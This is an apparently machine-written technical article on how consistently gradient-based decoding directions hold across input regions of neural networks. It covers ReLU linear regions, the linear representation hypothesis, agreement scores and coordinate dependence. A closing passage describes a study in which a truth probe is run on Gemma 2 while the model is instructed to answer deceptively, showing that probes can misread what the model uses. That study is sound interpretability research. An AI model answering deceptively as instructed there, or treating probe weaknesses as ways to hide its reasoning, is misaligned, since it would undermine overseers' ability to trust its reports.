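# How consistently a neural network's local decoding direction holds across input regions

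## Linear regions, Jacobians and the linear representation hypothesis

A neural network's local decoding direction at a given input is the direction in which some quantity read from the network changes fastest. The quantity might be the score the network gives the label "dog", or the odds it gives the word "queen" over the word "king". Interpretability researchers usually find a direction on one set of inputs and then use it on others, which raises the question of whether a direction that reads out a concept at one input still does so at another.

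A direction that decodes a property from a network's activations on some inputs sometimes fails on others. Activations are the numbers a layer produces for an input. A layer with 4,000 units produces 4,000 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in 4,000-dimensional space. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the input from the activations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3, an open language model from Google, to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. With no earlier conversation in the prompt, the probe cleanly separated the answers to held-out questions. Then they told the model that it was opposite day. After a few exchanges, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

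The probe might have learned "the answer the model should give" rather than factuality, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples included and replayed a conversation about whether the model is conscious. Scores on basic science questions stayed roughly the same, while scores on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" reversed. Steering along a fixed direction also had very different effects at different points in a conversation. The experiment shows that a direction can pass the usual held-out test and mean the opposite a few turns later. It does not show that any gradient changed direction, because the probe's weights stayed fixed while the activations changed.

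### Gradients and Jacobians

A readout is any single number that the network computes. Its gradient at an input gives how fast the readout changes as each input coordinate increases and the others stay fixed. The gradient points in the direction in which the readout increases fastest, and its length is the slope in that direction. The local decoding direction is this gradient scaled to length one.

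For several outputs at once, one stacks the gradients. The *Jacobian* is the matrix whose first row is the gradient of the first output, whose second row is the gradient of the second, and so on. The coordinates can be the pixels of an image, or they can be the activations at a chosen layer, in which case the Jacobian describes only the part of the network above that layer. For a small step d away from an input x,

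f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J(x)d,

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. How small the step has to be depends on the function. If f is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant, the formula is exact for steps of any size and the Jacobian is the same everywhere.

A linear probe is affine in the layer it reads, so its gradient with respect to that layer is its weight vector at every input. The local decoding direction can vary across inputs only when non-linear layers sit between the layer where one takes the derivative and the readout.

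### Why a ReLU network is affine in pieces

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. A unit with positive z is on, and passes z through unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. The *activation pattern* of an input is the record of which units are on and which are off for that input. (Conventions differ for a unit at exactly zero: *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) counts it as on, most other work as off. Nothing below turns on this.)

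Now fix the pattern. Every unit that is on multiplies its z by one and every unit that is off multiplies it by zero, so the only non-linear step in the network has become a multiplication by a constant. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, write this with diagonal matrices of ones and zeros. For a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices A₁, A₂, A₃ and on/off matrices D₁, D₂, the Jacobian is

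J = A₃ D₂ A₂ D₁ A₁.

The weights are the same for every input, and the on/off matrices depend only on the pattern. Two inputs with the same pattern therefore have the same Jacobian, however far apart they are.

A network with two inputs and two units is enough to see this at work:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Where | f(x) | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 0 | 2x₁ + x₂ | (2, 1) |
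| on | off | x₁ > 0, x₁ + x₂ < 0 | x₁ | (1, 0) |
| off | on | x₁ < 0, x₁ + x₂ > 0 | x₁ + x₂ | (1, 1) |
| off | off | x₁ < 0, x₁ + x₂ < 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Unit 1 switches at the vertical axis, and unit 2 switches at the diagonal running from upper left to lower right through the origin. These two lines divide the plane into four wedges. Both units are on in the 135-degree wedge to the right of the axis and above the diagonal, and both are off in the equally wide wedge opposite. The other two wedges are 45 degrees each. Only unit 1 is on in the lower one, just right of the axis, and only unit 2 is on in the upper one, just left of the axis.

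Along the straight path from (1, 1) to (−0.5, 1), the gradient of f is (2, 1) until the path meets the vertical axis, and (1, 1) after that. The function is continuous at the axis, but its gradient differs across the axis by (1, 0), the weight vector of the unit that switched. The gradient changes direction only at borders between regions.

Suppose someone measures the direction (2, 1) where both units are on and then uses it in the lower narrow wedge, where the gradient is (1, 0). A small step along (2, 1) still raises f at about 89 per cent of the best possible rate. In the wedge where both units are off, the gradient is zero, so the same step does not change f and there is no local decoding direction to compare with (2, 1). A change of region can therefore be nearly harmless or make a direction useless, and the presence of a border is not enough to determine which will happen.

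In deeper networks the borders are bent hyperplanes, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) describe in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. A second-layer unit's border is straight until it meets a first-layer unit's border, where the second-layer unit's gradient changes and its border can turn. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) searched along line segments for border points, where the slope of the output changes, and from those points alone recovered the first-layer weights of networks with up to four layers.

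### Activation regions and linear regions

An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. A *linear region* is a maximal connected set of inputs on which the network computes one affine function. In the example, the two kinds of region coincide because the four wedges have four different gradients. They differ when units switch on or off without changing the output's gradient. The function ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) has two full-dimensional activation regions, because one unit is on when x₁ > 0 and the other when x₁ < 0. It has only one linear region, because it equals x₁ everywhere.

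That case needs finely matched weights. Hanin and Rolnick point out a more common one, in which every unit in some layer is off. Nothing from earlier layers then reaches the output, so many activation regions merge into a single linear region where the output is constant. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that activation regions are always convex, while linear regions need not be.

The difference between activation regions and linear regions is small for most purposes. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, assume that activation regions whose patterns differ in one unit never share a slope, and say this holds for all weights outside a set of measure zero. That claim is slightly too strong. If all of a layer's units are inactive on both sides of a border between regions, they stay inactive there after a small change to the weights, so the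 networks in which such regions share a slope have positive measure. Hanin and Rolnick make the safer claim that, for generic weights, *most* activation regions lie in different linear regions.

Comparing counts of linear regions across papers requires checking how each paper defines a region. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use, and even whether regions include their borders can change the count. One of their examples is a six-unit network with three linear regions and seven activation regions, two of which have no area. All six definitions give the same count for the four-wedge function above.

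The linear region is a more useful unit than the activation pattern for studying local decoding directions, because the pattern can change without the gradient changing. Comparing patterns would then show a difference that no readout of the output could detect.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A network with a single linear region would have one decoding direction per readout, the same for every input. Real networks have very many regions, but researchers keep finding single directions that work across a wide range of inputs. The general claim behind these findings, the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), is that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matches the step from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues,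 2026) found five papers using the phrase up to 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025.

These papers do not all mean the same thing by it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three readings:

- A concept occupies a one-dimensional subspace, so that "woman" minus "man" runs parallel to "queen" minus "king".
- A linear probe can measure the concept. The log-odds that the output is French, say, are a linear function of the activations.
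- Adding a suitable steering vector changes the concept, for instance from English to French, and leaves other concepts alone.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why a probe's weights and a steering vector are different mathematical objects rather than two estimates of the same direction, even though both are stored as lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of the activations by ten and adjust the next layer to compensate, so that the network still computes the same function. A steering vector (1, 1) must become (10, 1) to have the same effect, because it has to move the enlarged coordinate ten times as far, but a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same reading. The two were identical before the change and now point almost 80 degrees apart.

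Gradients behave like probes, so a local decoding direction is evidence about how to read a concept out. The encoding direction is the direction in which activations move when the concept itself changes, and it can differ from the decoding direction even if the concept is perfectly linear for both decoding and encoding.

Park and colleagues prove that a concept's reading direction and steering direction coincide under a special inner product, chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal. In practice, they estimate this inner product from the inverse covariance of the output word vectors of LLaMA-2, a language model from Meta. But as Lee and colleagues stress, the proof covers only the last layer. There, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal the dot product of the final activation vector and the difference between the two output word vectors. The gradient of the log-odds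 is therefore that difference vector for every prompt. This consistency follows from the architecture and is not evidence of consistency in the middle layers, where experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering.

The one-dimensional reading has a separate problem, because language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs a plane. Lee and colleagues list this among the counterexamples to a strong LRH, which holds that *all* features are linear directions. Yao and colleagues regard it as compatible with linearity, because a plane is also a linear object. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), had already traced the confusion to an influential definition that conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger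 by scaling. Olah thinks the second claim is the one that matters, and on that view a circle need not be a counterexample.

The weak LRH holds that only *some* features are linear directions. It has plenty of supporting examples, but no counterexample can refute it, because any nonlinear feature may be one that the hypothesis doesn't cover. Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the LRH true?" is not a well-posed question. A claim becomes testable only once the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the dataset are fixed. Given these, plus an error measure and a tolerance, the feature is linearly represented if some linear map from the activations predicts it with an average error over the dataset within the tolerance. Whether the model *uses* the feature is a separate question, and answering it requires intervening on the activations and checking that the output changes as it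 should.

Each item on the list can change the result. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but redefining the features as "my stone" and "your stone" raised it to 99 per cent. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found came from changing the dataset, by putting a conversation before the prompts, while the model and probe stayed the same. A claim that a decoding direction is consistent needs to specify the same four items, and authors most easily leave the dataset vague.

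### Why transformers have no exact regions

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but the picture of flat regions with sharp borders does not hold for them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a transformer with softmax attention, layer normalisation and a smooth activation function such as GELU is real-analytic in its input embeddings, meaning that around every point the function equals a convergent power series. SiLU, another smooth activation function, is analytic too, since it multiplies its input z by the analytic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

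A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues use this fact to show that different prompts almost never produce the same final state. It also rules out linear regions. If a transformer were exactly affine on some small ball of inputs, the difference between the transformer and that affine function would be analytic and zero on the whole ball. Since the ball has volume, the difference would be zero everywhere, and the entire transformer would be one affine function, which no useful language model is. Putting ReLUs back into the network would not restore linear regions, because attention and normalisation would still make the function nonlinear within each activation pattern.

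In a smooth model, the gradient can change gradually from any input to the next, with no boundary marking the change. The change may be small, since a smooth function can be very nearly linear over a long stretch. But a shared activation pattern no longer guarantees that two inputs have the same Jacobian, so one has to compute the gradients at both inputs and compare them.

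## How to score agreement between local decoding directions

The simplest way to compare two gradients is to take the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Comparing hundreds of gradients requires a summary measure, and the common ones can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. The result also depends on the choice of gradients.

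### What fixes a local decoding direction

To define the direction exactly, split the network at a chosen layer. The lower part turns an input x into activations h(x), and the upper part turns those activations into one number, the readout s. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split models this way to measure which concepts a decision depends on. One of their readouts is the logit of a class, meaning its raw score before conversion to a probability. The gradient and the local decoding direction at x are

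g(x) = ∇s(h(x)) and u(x) = g(x) / ‖g(x)‖,

where the derivative is with respect to the activations and ‖·‖ denotes length. In a language model one must also name a token position, because each layer has a separate activation vector for every token.

The agreement score depends on the readout, the quantity whose gradients are compared. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves a classifier's probabilities unchanged, so part of a single logit's gradient may have no bearing on the prediction. Taking the difference between two logits cancels that part. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (Kim and Kim, 2018) uses the logit for "9" minus the logit for "4" in a network trained on handwritten digits. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) uses the difference between the two largest logits at each point, so the pair can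 change between points. If "9" and "4" are the top two and swap ranks, the readout changes sign, and a cosine near 1 becomes a cosine near −1 although neither logit's gradient has changed. Zhang and Wu took short steps in directions that initially leave every logit unchanged, so swaps were probably rare. Across a whole dataset, however, their method would compare gradients of different quantities.

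With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the log-odds. The two gradients point the same way, but the factor p(1 − p) is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. Any score that uses the raw lengths of probability gradients would therefore give almost no weight to inputs on which the network is confident.

The set of inputs determines what kind of consistency one is measuring:

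- *Neighbouring regions.* Zhang and Wu started from each of 1,000 test images, moved a distance of up to 0.2 in 100 random directions, and took one point from every distinct region they met.
- *Points on a path.* Kim and Kim drew straight lines from images of one digit to images of another and recorded how the slope along the line changed at each border.
- *A dataset.* One computes the gradient at a sample of inputs, whether or not they are close together.

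Agreement between neighbours does not imply agreement across a dataset. A direction that turns by one degree at each border has a cosine of 0.9998 with its neighbour, but after 180 borders it can point the opposite way. Slopes along a path can also miss part of the change between regions. Because the function is continuous, the gradient changes at a border only by a vector perpendicular to that border, so the slope reflects the whole change only if the path crosses at a right angle.

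### Decoding and encoding directions

Gradients are decoding directions, so a high consistency score does not show that the encoding directions also agree. A clear account of the difference comes from brain imaging, where researchers used to assume that a large classifier weight on a sensor meant the sensor picked up the activity they were studying.

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows why this is a mistake. Suppose that one sensor records the signal plus a heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, which gives the weights (1, −1). This is the decoding direction, which Haufe and colleagues call a *filter*. The signal appears only in the first sensor, so the encoding direction, which they call a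 *pattern*, is (1, 0). Their full term is "activation pattern", which has nothing to do with which ReLUs are on.

If Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements x, the pattern that belongs to a filter w is

a = Σw / var(w·x).

In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the average value of the first measurement, yet the optimal filter is proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the second. The second measurement helps because its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. The second measurement has a variance of 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30 with the first, so the second entry of Σw is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, and the pattern is proportional to (1, 0). The filter and the pattern are 63 degrees apart. The filter's output correlates at 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first measurement alone.

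Haufe and colleagues say that one can read a filter as a pattern only if the measurements are uncorrelated. The exact condition for a single filter w is that w is an eigenvector of Σ, so multiplying it by Σ changes its length but not its direction. This holds for every filter only if the data vary equally in all directions.

The same distinction between decoding and encoding directions applies inside networks. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use the decoding direction to find where a concept such as "sky" appears in an image. They estimate the encoding direction with the same covariance formula and move the activations along it to test how the prediction responds to more or less sky.

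A gradient is a filter, so a network can have the same gradient, (1, 2), on two groups of inputs whose encoding directions differ. The encoding direction is (1, 0) where the activations have the covariance in the example above, and (1, 2) where they vary equally in all directions. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the related argument that a probe's successful linear decoding is not enough to establish a linear representation, and proposes "reverse predictivity" as one of three further tests.

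### Scores for a set of gradients

Take n non-zero gradients and scale each to unit length, giving u₁, …, uₙ. The *mean pairwise cosine* c is the average of uᵢ·uⱼ over all pairs of different gradients. The *length of the mean unit gradient* is

R = ‖(u₁ + … + uₙ) / n‖.

The four-wedge network of the previous section has three non-zero gradients, (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their pairwise cosines are 0.894, 0.949 and 0.707, so the mean, c, is about 0.85. The unit gradients add up to (2.60, 1.15), a vector of length 2.85, and dividing by 3 gives an R of about 0.95.

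A small step in a direction other than u(x) raises the readout at a fraction of the best possible rate, equal to the cosine between the two directions. R is the highest average fraction that a single direction can achieve across all inputs, and the direction of the mean unit gradient achieves it. In the example, this direction gets 95 per cent of the best possible rate on average.

If n is known, each score can be computed from the other, since c = (nR² − 1) / (n − 1). Computing R and converting it to c is faster than comparing every pair of gradients, because R takes a single pass, while 10,000 gradients form about 50 million pairs.

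A different kind of score comes from engineering, where a simulation may have a hundred input parameters but respond strongly to only a few combinations of them. Constantine, Dow and Wang (2013), in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice*, find those combinations with the *gradient second-moment matrix*

C = E[ggᵀ],

where ggᵀ is the table of products of every pair of gradient entries and E is the average over inputs. Machine-learning researchers call it the average gradient outer product. According to *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014), the idea began in statistics as a way to explore the structure of regression functions.

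The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular, and Constantine and colleagues prove that each eigenvalue is the average squared slope of the function along its eigenvector. The *top eigenvalue share*, λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …), is therefore the fraction of the total squared slope that lies along the single direction that captures the most of it. Constantine and colleagues call the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors the active subspace. C is like a covariance matrix, but without the mean subtracted. If the mean were subtracted, identical gradients would give a matrix of zeros, so C could not measure their agreement.

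For the three unit gradients, the sum of the uuᵀ matrices has rows (2.3, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.7). Its eigenvalues are 2.70 and 0.30, so the top share is about 0.90. Constantine and colleagues use raw gradients, which would give 0.95 here because (2, 1) would count five times as much as (1, 0). Unit gradients are better for comparing directions, but they discard length, which needs separate measures such as the ratio of gradient sizes or the departure scale (the perturbation size at which the response stops being nearly linear).

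With unit gradients, the top eigenvalue share is at least R², because the average of a set of squares is at least the square of the average, and it can be much larger. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x₁| as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁). The gradient of this function is (1, 0) on one side and (−1, 0) on the other. The mean of these two vectors is zero, so R² is 0, but the top share is 1 because both vectors lie on the same line.

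| Score | (2, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | g and −g |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.85 | −1 |
| Length of mean unit gradient | 0.95 | 0 |
| Top eigenvalue share, unit gradients | 0.90 | 1 |

More generally, Constantine and colleagues note that any function of the form f(x) = h(a·x) has a matrix C of rank one, because its gradient is always a multiple of a. The top share is therefore 1, even if h rises and falls many times.

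The appropriate score depends on how the direction will be used. If a fixed vector will be added to the activations, the sign must be the same across regions, or the vector will raise the readout on some inputs and lower it on others. The sign doesn't matter for removing the activations' component along a line, so the eigenvalue share is the relevant score for that use.

Two networks can also match on all three scores and still differ in an important way. Suppose half of one network's gradients point in one direction and half point in another at right angles to it. In a second network, every pair of gradients is 60 degrees apart, which is possible in a space with enough dimensions. With many gradients, both networks have a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.5, an R of about 0.71 and a top eigenvalue share of about 0.5. These scores don't show that only the first network's gradients form two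 perfectly consistent groups. The second eigenvalue's share does distinguish the networks, because it is 0.5 in the first and close to zero in the second. A histogram of the pairwise cosines would also show the difference.

### Scores for whole Jacobians

A readout that is a weighted sum of the network's outputs, with weights r, has the gradient Jᵀr, where J is the Jacobian. A supplement to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that, because averaging is linear, the average of these gradients across inputs is J̄ᵀr, where J̄ is the averaged Jacobian. A small step in that direction raises the readout fastest on average. Because the gradients are not normalized before averaging, inputs with longer gradients have more influence on the result.

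To measure agreement for all readouts at once, one can compute the *relative spread* of the Jacobians around their mean,

S = √(E‖J − J̄‖²) / ‖J̄‖,

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of all squared entries. S is zero if the Jacobians are identical and grows as they differ. Treating the three example gradients as one-row Jacobians gives a mean of (4/3, 2/3) and an S of about 0.45.

Relative spread, S, does not distinguish changes in the gradient's direction from changes in its length. Constantine and colleagues use the function exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂) as an illustration, on the square where both inputs run from −1 to 1. Its gradient points along (0.7, 0.3) everywhere, so every direction score is perfect. But the gradient is about seven times longer in one corner than in the opposite one, so S is 0.44, almost the same as for three gradients that spread over 45 degrees. Scaling each Jacobian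 to norm 1 before averaging removes differences in overall size.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, score one input direction at a time. For a step v, the product Jv is the change in the outputs, and their coherence score is the length of the average change divided by the average length of the change:

ρ(v) = ‖E[Jv]‖ / E‖Jv‖.

For the example gradients, a step along (2, 1) changes f in proportion to 5, 2 and 3, which are all positive, so ρ is 1. A step along (1, −2) gives 0, 1 and −1, so ρ is 0. The same Jacobians are fully coherent along one direction and fully incoherent along another, which a single number such as S cannot show. With only one output, ρ is 1 whenever the changes share a sign, regardless of their sizes.

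For language models, Ostrow and colleagues split the score into "lag coherence" and "context coherence". They get the first by averaging each context's response over the later token positions where the effect appears, and the second by then averaging across contexts. Reversing the order of averaging would change the split. They also warn that an averaged Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. The average of the three unit gradients, for example, has length 0.95 rather than 1.

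The remaining common score compares *leading singular subspaces*. A singular value decomposition ranks perpendicular input directions by how much the Jacobian amplifies them. The columns of matrices V₁ and V₂ are the top k directions of each Jacobian, and the singular values of V₁ᵀV₂ are the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. All the angles are zero if the top k directions of both Jacobians span the same subspace. Flipping a Jacobian's sign does not change the angles, so J and −J agree perfectly.

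Scores that compare only the top singular directions can also exaggerate a difference. For example, two diagonal Jacobians with entries (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) have a relative spread of only 0.5 per cent around their mean, but their top directions are at right angles because the small change reverses the order of two nearly equal singular values. Choosing k so that there is a large gap between the kth singular value and the next avoids this problem. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) gives the same advice for the eigenvalues of C, because a large gap lets random sampling estimate the leading subspace accurately.

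### Taking the measurement

A measurement of consistency for one readout goes as follows.

1. Fix the readout, the layer, the token position if there is one, and the rule for choosing inputs.
2. Compute the gradient at each input. In a ReLU network, one computation per activation pattern is enough.
3. Count the zero gradients and set them aside.
4. Scale the others to unit length and compute R, c and the eigenvalue shares. Constantine and colleagues get the eigenvalues without building C, by placing the gradients, each divided by √n, side by side in a matrix and squaring its singular values.
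5. Compute the same scores for a baseline.
6. Report the scores with the number of gradients, the weighting and the spread of the pairwise cosines.

The baseline matters because chance agreement depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine that averages zero and typically differs from zero by about 1/√d. That is 0.036 for the 784 pixels of a small digit image and 0.016 for a layer with 4,000 units. Beating the random baseline is a very weak form of consistency. With 4,000 units, a mean cosine of 0.1 would be far above chance, but a typical pair of gradients would still be 84 degrees apart.

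R and the top eigenvalue share are biased upward when there are few gradients, but c is not. For n random directions, R is about 1/√n in any number of dimensions, which is about 0.32 for ten gradients and 0.10 for a hundred. An R of 0.3 from ten gradients is therefore no evidence of agreement. The top share cannot fall below 1/n.

Random directions are also too weak a baseline if a network's gradients lie mostly in the same few dimensions, whatever the readout. Even the gradients for "dog minus cat" at one image and "truck minus ship" at another might then have a high cosine. Using such unrelated readouts as the baseline shows how much of the agreement is specific to the concept. Ostrow and colleagues took a similar precaution for their coherence scores, comparing their directions with the principal components of the activations as well as with random directions.

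The agreement score also depends on how regions are weighted. In the active-subspace literature, "on average" always means weighted by a chosen probability density, as *A probabilistic framework for approximating functions in active subspaces* (2018) stresses. Zhang and Wu use one point per region, so a sliver counts as much as a region that contains most of the data. In the four-wedge network, counting each non-zero region once gives a mean pairwise cosine of 0.85. Drawing pairs of inputs evenly from all angles, excluding the wedge with zero gradient, gives 0.94, because 60 per cent of the inputs fall in the widest wedge and many pairs share a region. Both figures are valid, but weighting by region describes the function's geometry, while weighting by data describes what someone who uses a fixed direction on that data will encounter.

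Constantine and colleagues warn that if a function varies only in a small part of its domain, gradients sampled at random points may not reveal the directions in which it varies. This can happen under either weighting.

How one handles zero gradients can change a score more than the weighting does. Leaving them out gives the R of 0.95 above. Counting the fourth wedge as a zero vector lowers R to 0.71, but then a lower score could mean either that the direction changed or that there was no direction. Reporting R for the non-zero gradients together with the fraction of inputs where the gradient is zero, which is 37.5 per cent of the plane in the four-wedge network, is clearer. The eigenvalue share doesn't show how common zero gradients are, since they add nothing to any eigenvalue. Smooth networks rarely have gradients of exactly zero, but rounding error can determine the direction of very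 small ones, so one needs a minimum length below which a gradient counts as zero.

### Why the scores depend on coordinates

All these cosines assume that a unit of one activation is comparable to a unit of another. If we multiply the activations by an invertible matrix A and adjust the next layer to compensate, every gradient g becomes A⁻ᵀg, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A. Probe weights change in the same way.

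In the worked example, multiplying the second coordinate by ten divides the second entry of each gradient by ten. The gradients become (2, 0.1), (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the mean pairwise cosine rises from 0.85 to 0.998. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten instead gives (0.2, 1), (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 1), and the mean falls to 0.43. Neither change alters the function. For any two gradients that are not parallel, some change of coordinates makes them perpendicular and another makes them almost parallel.

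In their audit of common measures, Yao and colleagues find that only rotations and uniform rescaling leave cosines, principal angles and ratios of eigenvalues unchanged. Every invertible change of coordinates preserves the span of a set of vectors and its dimension. Perfect agreement therefore doesn't depend on the coordinates. If all the gradients are positive multiples of one vector, they remain so after any such change, and R and the top share stay at 1, but a score of 0.85 can change.

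The problem is more serious at some layers than at others. Pixels share a common unit, so cosines between pixel gradients have a natural meaning. In a ReLU network, doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged, so the relative scale of hidden units is partly an accident of training. Yao and colleagues show that there is even more freedom in the queries and keys of an attention head, the vectors whose dot products determine which tokens the head attends to. In ordinary attention, a change to the keys can compensate for almost any linear change to the queries. These changes don't affect the residual stream, the running sum that passes from layer to layer, so angles are safer to compare there.

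Ostrow and colleagues' coherence score for a step v does not depend on how one scales the layer where the step is taken, as long as v changes along with the coordinates, because Jv then stays the same. The score still depends on how one measures length at the output.

The other way out is to choose an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles that changes along with the coordinates. For a positive-definite matrix M, the cosine between two gradients becomes

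gᵀMg′ / √(gᵀMg · g′ᵀMg′).

The ordinary cosine is the case where M is the identity matrix. Park and colleagues' inner product takes M to be the inverse covariance of the output word vectors. Those vectors change with the coordinates in the same way as gradients do, so the cosine under this inner product is the same in every coordinate system. The direction of fastest change, which is the one with the greatest change per unit of length, also depends on M. Under this inner product it is Mg rather than g.

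M can also be Σ, the covariance of the activations. The cosine is then the correlation between the linear readouts g·h and g′·h across the data, and it too is the same in every coordinate system. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, Σg′ is the pattern of g′ up to scale, so the numerator compares one gradient's filter with the other's pattern. With the noise covariance from their two-measurement example, the mean cosine for (2, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) rises from 0.85 to 0.97, because the three gradients differ mainly in how they weight the second measurement, which varies little in that data.

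Using an inner product makes the agreement score independent of arbitrary coordinates, but the score then depends on which inner product is chosen. Two gradients can look alike under the activation covariance only because the data never vary in the direction where they disagree, and an input from outside the data could reveal the difference. Low cosines also need careful interpretation. Yao and colleagues cite an argument by Golechha and colleagues that vectors in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly perpendicular anyway, and that whitening, which rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, can also make vectors nearly perpendicular.

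## What linear representation implies about gradients

Suppose a readout gets a low consistency score. One might take this as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, by the following argument:

1. The network represents a concept as a direction in activation space.
2. The network reads the concept along that direction.
3. So the gradient of the readout points the same way everywhere.

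A concept can be a direction even if the gradients disagree. Most versions of the linear representation hypothesis don't claim that the network reads the concept along its direction, and even a network that does can have gradients that point in opposite directions.

Let x be the activations at the layer where one takes the gradient, rather than the network's input, and let f(x) be the readout.

### "The concept is a direction"

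Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Under *linear representation*, the activations are a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the strength of concept i and aᵢ is its encoding direction. Under *linear accessibility*, each concept has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with x gives zᵢ, up to a small error. If a readout consists of such a probe, its gradient is bᵢ, not aᵢ.

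As in the heartbeat example, the two vectors can differ even when the probe works perfectly. But linear representation doesn't guarantee that a working probe exists. If at most k of the m concepts are present at once, a layer needs only on the order of k log(m/k) units for some nonlinear method to recover them all. Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) units, and that on the order of k² log m is enough. The number of units needed for linear probes therefore grows almost with the square of k, rather than in proportion to k.

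Even when a layer represents a concept linearly, the gradient of an accurate readout can change direction between input regions. Suppose a layer with two units represents three concepts with encoding directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), where at most one concept is present at a time and strengths are never negative. A linear probe for the third concept would have to output zero when either of the others is present, so its direction would need a dot product of zero with both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the zero vector satisfies this, and its output is always zero. But the smaller of x₁ and x₂ gives the third concept's strength exactly, and a network can compute it as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The gradient of this readout is (0, 1) where x₁ is larger and (1, 0) where x₂ is larger, so the gradients in the two regions are at right angles.

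### "The network reads the concept along that direction"

A layer can contain a concept that the rest of the network does not use. A probe can recover b perfectly from activations (a, b), but if the readout is f = a, the gradient of f is (1, 0) everywhere. The consistency score is therefore also perfect, but it provides no information about b.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for this gap in Gemma 2, an earlier relative of the model in the opposite-day experiment. They took a published truth probe and ran it on factual statements while the model was under instruction to answer deceptively. To compare the probe with the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, which approximates the activations as a sum of a few feature directions chosen from a large learned set, here 16,384. They ranked these features in two ways:

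- by the size of the dot product between the feature's direction and the probe's weights;
- by the average size of the derivative of the "True" logit minus the "False" logit with respect to the feature's strength.

By the chain rule, that derivative is the dot product of the feature's direction with the gradient. The experiment therefore compares a probe with a set of gradients, one feature at a time. The lists shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with about 0.6 expected by chance, and their rank correlation was only 0.10.

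Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the activations and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that only the probe ranked high changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. When they ranked features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the difference was smaller, at 12 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones. This suggests that probe-only features also affect answers, but less than shared features do. The derivative ranking averages absolute values, so a feature that pushes towards "True" on half the inputs and "False" on the rest would still rank high.

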